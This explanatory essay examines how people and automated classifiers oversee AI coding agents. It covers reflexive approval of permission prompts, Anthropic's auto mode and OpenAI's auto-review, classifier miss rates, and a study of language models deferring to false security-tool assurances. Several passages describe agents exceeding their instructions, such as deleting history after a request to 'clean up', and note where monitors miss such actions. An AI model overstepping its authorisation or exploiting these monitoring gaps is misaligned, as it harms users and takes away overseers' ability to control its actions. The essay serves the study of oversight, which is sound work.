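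Nearly all the requests are harmless, which makes reading them feel pointless. Suppose one in 1,000 is dangerous, and that she spends ten seconds reading each request, catches 70% of the dangerous ones and never rejects a harmless one. By the checking formula, reading is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would do harm equivalent to losing more than about four hours of her time. Deleting a company's customer records would do far more harm than that and overwriting a scratch file far less, but the prompts for the two can look much alike.

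### What users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Like other low override rates, these figures don't show that people have stopped checking, since perhaps only a few requests deserved rejection. Anthropic accepts that most of the requested commands are probably safe but thinks many users approve them by reflex.

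Other figures support that suspicion. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but they evidently do disagree with the agent when they have something substantial to consider. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

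### Clicking through or watching

People approve an AI agent's actions automatically more often as they gain experience with it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That would be a change from consent to veto, and it could improve oversight, since someone following the whole job may see that it is going wrong even when no single command looks suspicious.

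The rise in interruptions may not mean that experienced users watch more closely. A user who approves each step can stop an action by rejecting it, so she has little need to interrupt. Suppose interruptions happen only in automatically approved sessions, always in 25% of turns, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If automatically approved sessions grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall interruption rate doubles from 5% to 10% without anyone watching more closely. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, and may have differed from the others at the start.

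Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than oversight. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they already had enough help. Anthropic, which used Claude to classify the reasons, did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common ones.

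In a later experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if they approved it. The command was rejected by 143 testers, or 13.6%. Anthropic reports that about 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

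Anthropic presents this as evidence that people tire of prompts, and used it to justify a change to its product. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have always clicked faster. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since 83% of testers who saw the command early approved it. The testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake would not have harmed them. Programmers protecting their own work might do better, though probably not well enough to make prompts a reliable safeguard.

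The experiment did not test people who watch instead of approving. To test whether watching works, Anthropic could plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command in automatically approved sessions and count how many users at each level of experience interrupt. It could also publish the interruption rate for automatically approved sessions alone, and how long after a harmful action users usually interrupted. Delay often matters little, because most actions can be reversed. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API are irreversible. But at that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones.

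Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that an organisation could also check whether users spend longer on a request when the agent's work is more complex, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. If people approve faster while the requests get harder, they have probably stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that people may change their behaviour just to score well. For example, a user who knows that her employer times her approvals can wait ten seconds before clicking without reviewing the request any more carefully.

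### Why approval wears thin

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. The user has to judge whether each action is safe while trying to finish her own task, and the information she needs is long, technical and scattered. To judge one command, she has to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the command might affect, so she looks for shortcuts. In a study they cite, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Checking the plan closely and then approving the actions without checking them would be sensible only if the agent kept to its plan.

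People get less practice the longer an agent does the work for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because people then have to take over in rare and difficult cases with skills they have hardly used. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop is also possible. If developers count approvals as success when they train an agent, they may end up with one that produces confident, simplified plans that tired people readily approve. Mitchell and colleagues have not measured this loop. They argue from other people's research, some of it on chatbots and some of it based on users' accounts of their own boredom.

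One of more than twenty proposed remedies is to ask users for their reasons at high-stakes moments, before the agent goes ahead. The screen might show the question, "What assumption does this approval rest on?" A programmer about to approve a deletion might answer that the folder holds only test data, and then realise that she hasn't checked.

This proposal reverses the arrangement in the Polish job centres, where clerks had to justify only disagreement. But people can treat a required reason as a formality, as Kentucky's judges could. At 30 seconds each, giving reasons for 100 requests would also take 50 minutes a day, while the three riskiest would take a minute and a half. The proposal can therefore work only if something else has already removed most of the prompts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on similar questions in AI-assisted search but report no trial with agents.

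### Fewer prompts and automated screening

A developer can remove many approval prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer and the internet, and needs approval only to go outside it. If the limits are well chosen, prompts become rare enough to deserve attention. But each new task may need another exception, and a user who finds the limits tiresome can switch them off.

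Both companies have gone further and let software answer the remaining requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes sending each request to a separate AI agent instead of a person, and calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In internal use, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, which implies that about 8% of actions needed review. OpenAI reports that sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The company measured the approval rate against requests that users had already approved, so it mainly shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions users would approve. If those users were approving by habit, agreement with them is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI tested safety separately on partly artificial cases.

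Claude Code's version, called auto mode, allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can review later. A classifier model sorts the rest into safe and unsafe. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user gets manual prompts again. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps.

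Screening will probably lead people to defer to yet another tool. A programmer who sees no warning may assume that nothing is wrong, which leads to omission errors and gives her even less practice at judging commands. How much harm this does depends on how well people were checking before. The classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone, so almost no protection is lost if reviewers like these stop checking.

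If a careful reviewer stops checking the agent's actions, many more unauthorized ones could go through. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and both posts advise people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

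The misses also show that the hardest checks to automate are those that depend on what the user authorised. Mitchell and colleagues would let software verify properties that need no human judgement, but Anthropic's classifier also has to determine whether the user authorised the action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not clearly permit the agent to delete the work's history.

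Screening and human approval could also work together if people saw only what the software had flagged. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary internal use. If it catches 83% of dangerous ones, about one blocked action in six would be dangerous. A programmer would see roughly five requests instead of 1,000 and would have good cause to read them. Asking for her reasons might be worth the time for these requests. She would still miss whatever the classifier let through, so someone would have to examine a sample of the actions it allowed.

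### Language models that defer to a tool

A model that replaces a human reviewer may also accept a tool's findings too readily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested language models that checked code for security flaws with help from a static-analysis tool, which inspects a program without running it. They took 916 pairs of functions, which are short pieces of a program, from a public collection. Each pair contained a flawed function and its corrected version. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four companies.

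The researchers built the tool themselves so that they could control whether its notes were true. For each risky operation, a note stated which safety checks the code contained and what remained unprotected. In some audits, the notes gave a false assurance that a flawed function contained the check it was missing. In others, they gave a false alarm that a corrected function lacked a check it actually had. Every model took part in both kinds of audit. The researchers compared these audits with others of the same functions, in which the notes about the same operations were true. A model could detect either falsehood by reading the code.

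Showing all of the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. False assurances did harm. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. False alarms helped the same model, which correctly cleared 67% of the corrected functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms. It apparently went to the flagged line, found the check, and became more confident that the function was safe. It disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms, but in only 28% of its answers to false assurances.

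Accuracy alone can hide this pattern, because a false alarm can't do much to a model that already flags nearly everything. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

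The researchers measured the effect of false assurances on flawed functions and of false alarms on corrected ones. If a model followed both kinds of note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. They then wrote down their prediction before testing seven new models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 points, and false alarms moved them away from "flawed" by 6 points. The average asymmetry was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 24. Not every model fitted the pattern. One of the seven, which flagged most functions, was hardly affected by either kind of note, and a model from the earlier tests disputed assurances more often than alarms.

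Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how many flawed functions the models found despite false assurances.

| Change | Model and functions | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, original functions | 64% | 82% |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, new functions | 38% | 45% |
| Check claims separately and show which are false | deepseek-chat, new functions | 54% | 66% |
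| Check claims separately and show which are false | qwen-plus, new functions | 78% | 84% |

The gain from rewording could have been chance when the researchers tested it on new functions, though it had looked excellent before that. Separate checking held up better. The researchers first asked the model to compare each claim with the code, then gave it an audit prompt that listed the claims the code contradicted. The gain was statistically significant for deepseek-chat but not for qwen-plus, and deepseek-chat did no worse when the notes were true. Printing the contradicting line of code beside a false note did not help. Having the model give its own verdict first did little against false assurances, though it made true notes more useful.

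### Whether a model defers for the same reason as a person

Liu and Gao see a resemblance to human automation bias. A model told that a check is missing has reason to search for it, while a model told that the check exists has reason to move on. Skitka similarly attributed her students' errors to not looking at the gauges. The best evidence that models behave this way comes from deepseek-chat, which refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms when told to check each claim. It could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't test it during an audit.

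However, a model receives the whole function as input, so it can't fail to look at part of it as a student can fail to look at a gauge. At most, its written reasoning skips the relevant line, and written reasoning does not always reveal what determined the answer. Refuting a false assurance may also be harder than refuting a false alarm, because the model has to establish that a check is missing rather than find one that exists. Across 57 pairs of flawed and corrected functions, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm about the corrected function in 48 pairs, but every false assurance about the flawed one in only 36.

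Several causes of human deference, such as wanting to protect a career or finish a queue early, have no obvious counterpart in a model. In Anthropic's experiment, people rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, while the classifier's rejection rate stayed flat. People tend to follow false alarms, as Skitka's students and the airline pilots did, while these models often disputed them. Models may also defer because developers often train them in ways that encourage agreement with users. Liu and Gao could not separate the effect of this training from a habit of ending the search early, or from the effect of telling a model that it is a security auditor.

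The same remedy can help both people and models even if their errors have different causes. Telling either to be careful has had unreliable results, and both do better when someone makes the comparison a separate task, as Skitka did in her written studies. Anthropic's classifier never sees the agent's explanations of why an action is safe, which removes one source of false assurances. When Anthropic included those explanations and the results from the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The company suggests that the agent's account of its own work may influence the decision, but also that a shorter record is easier to judge.
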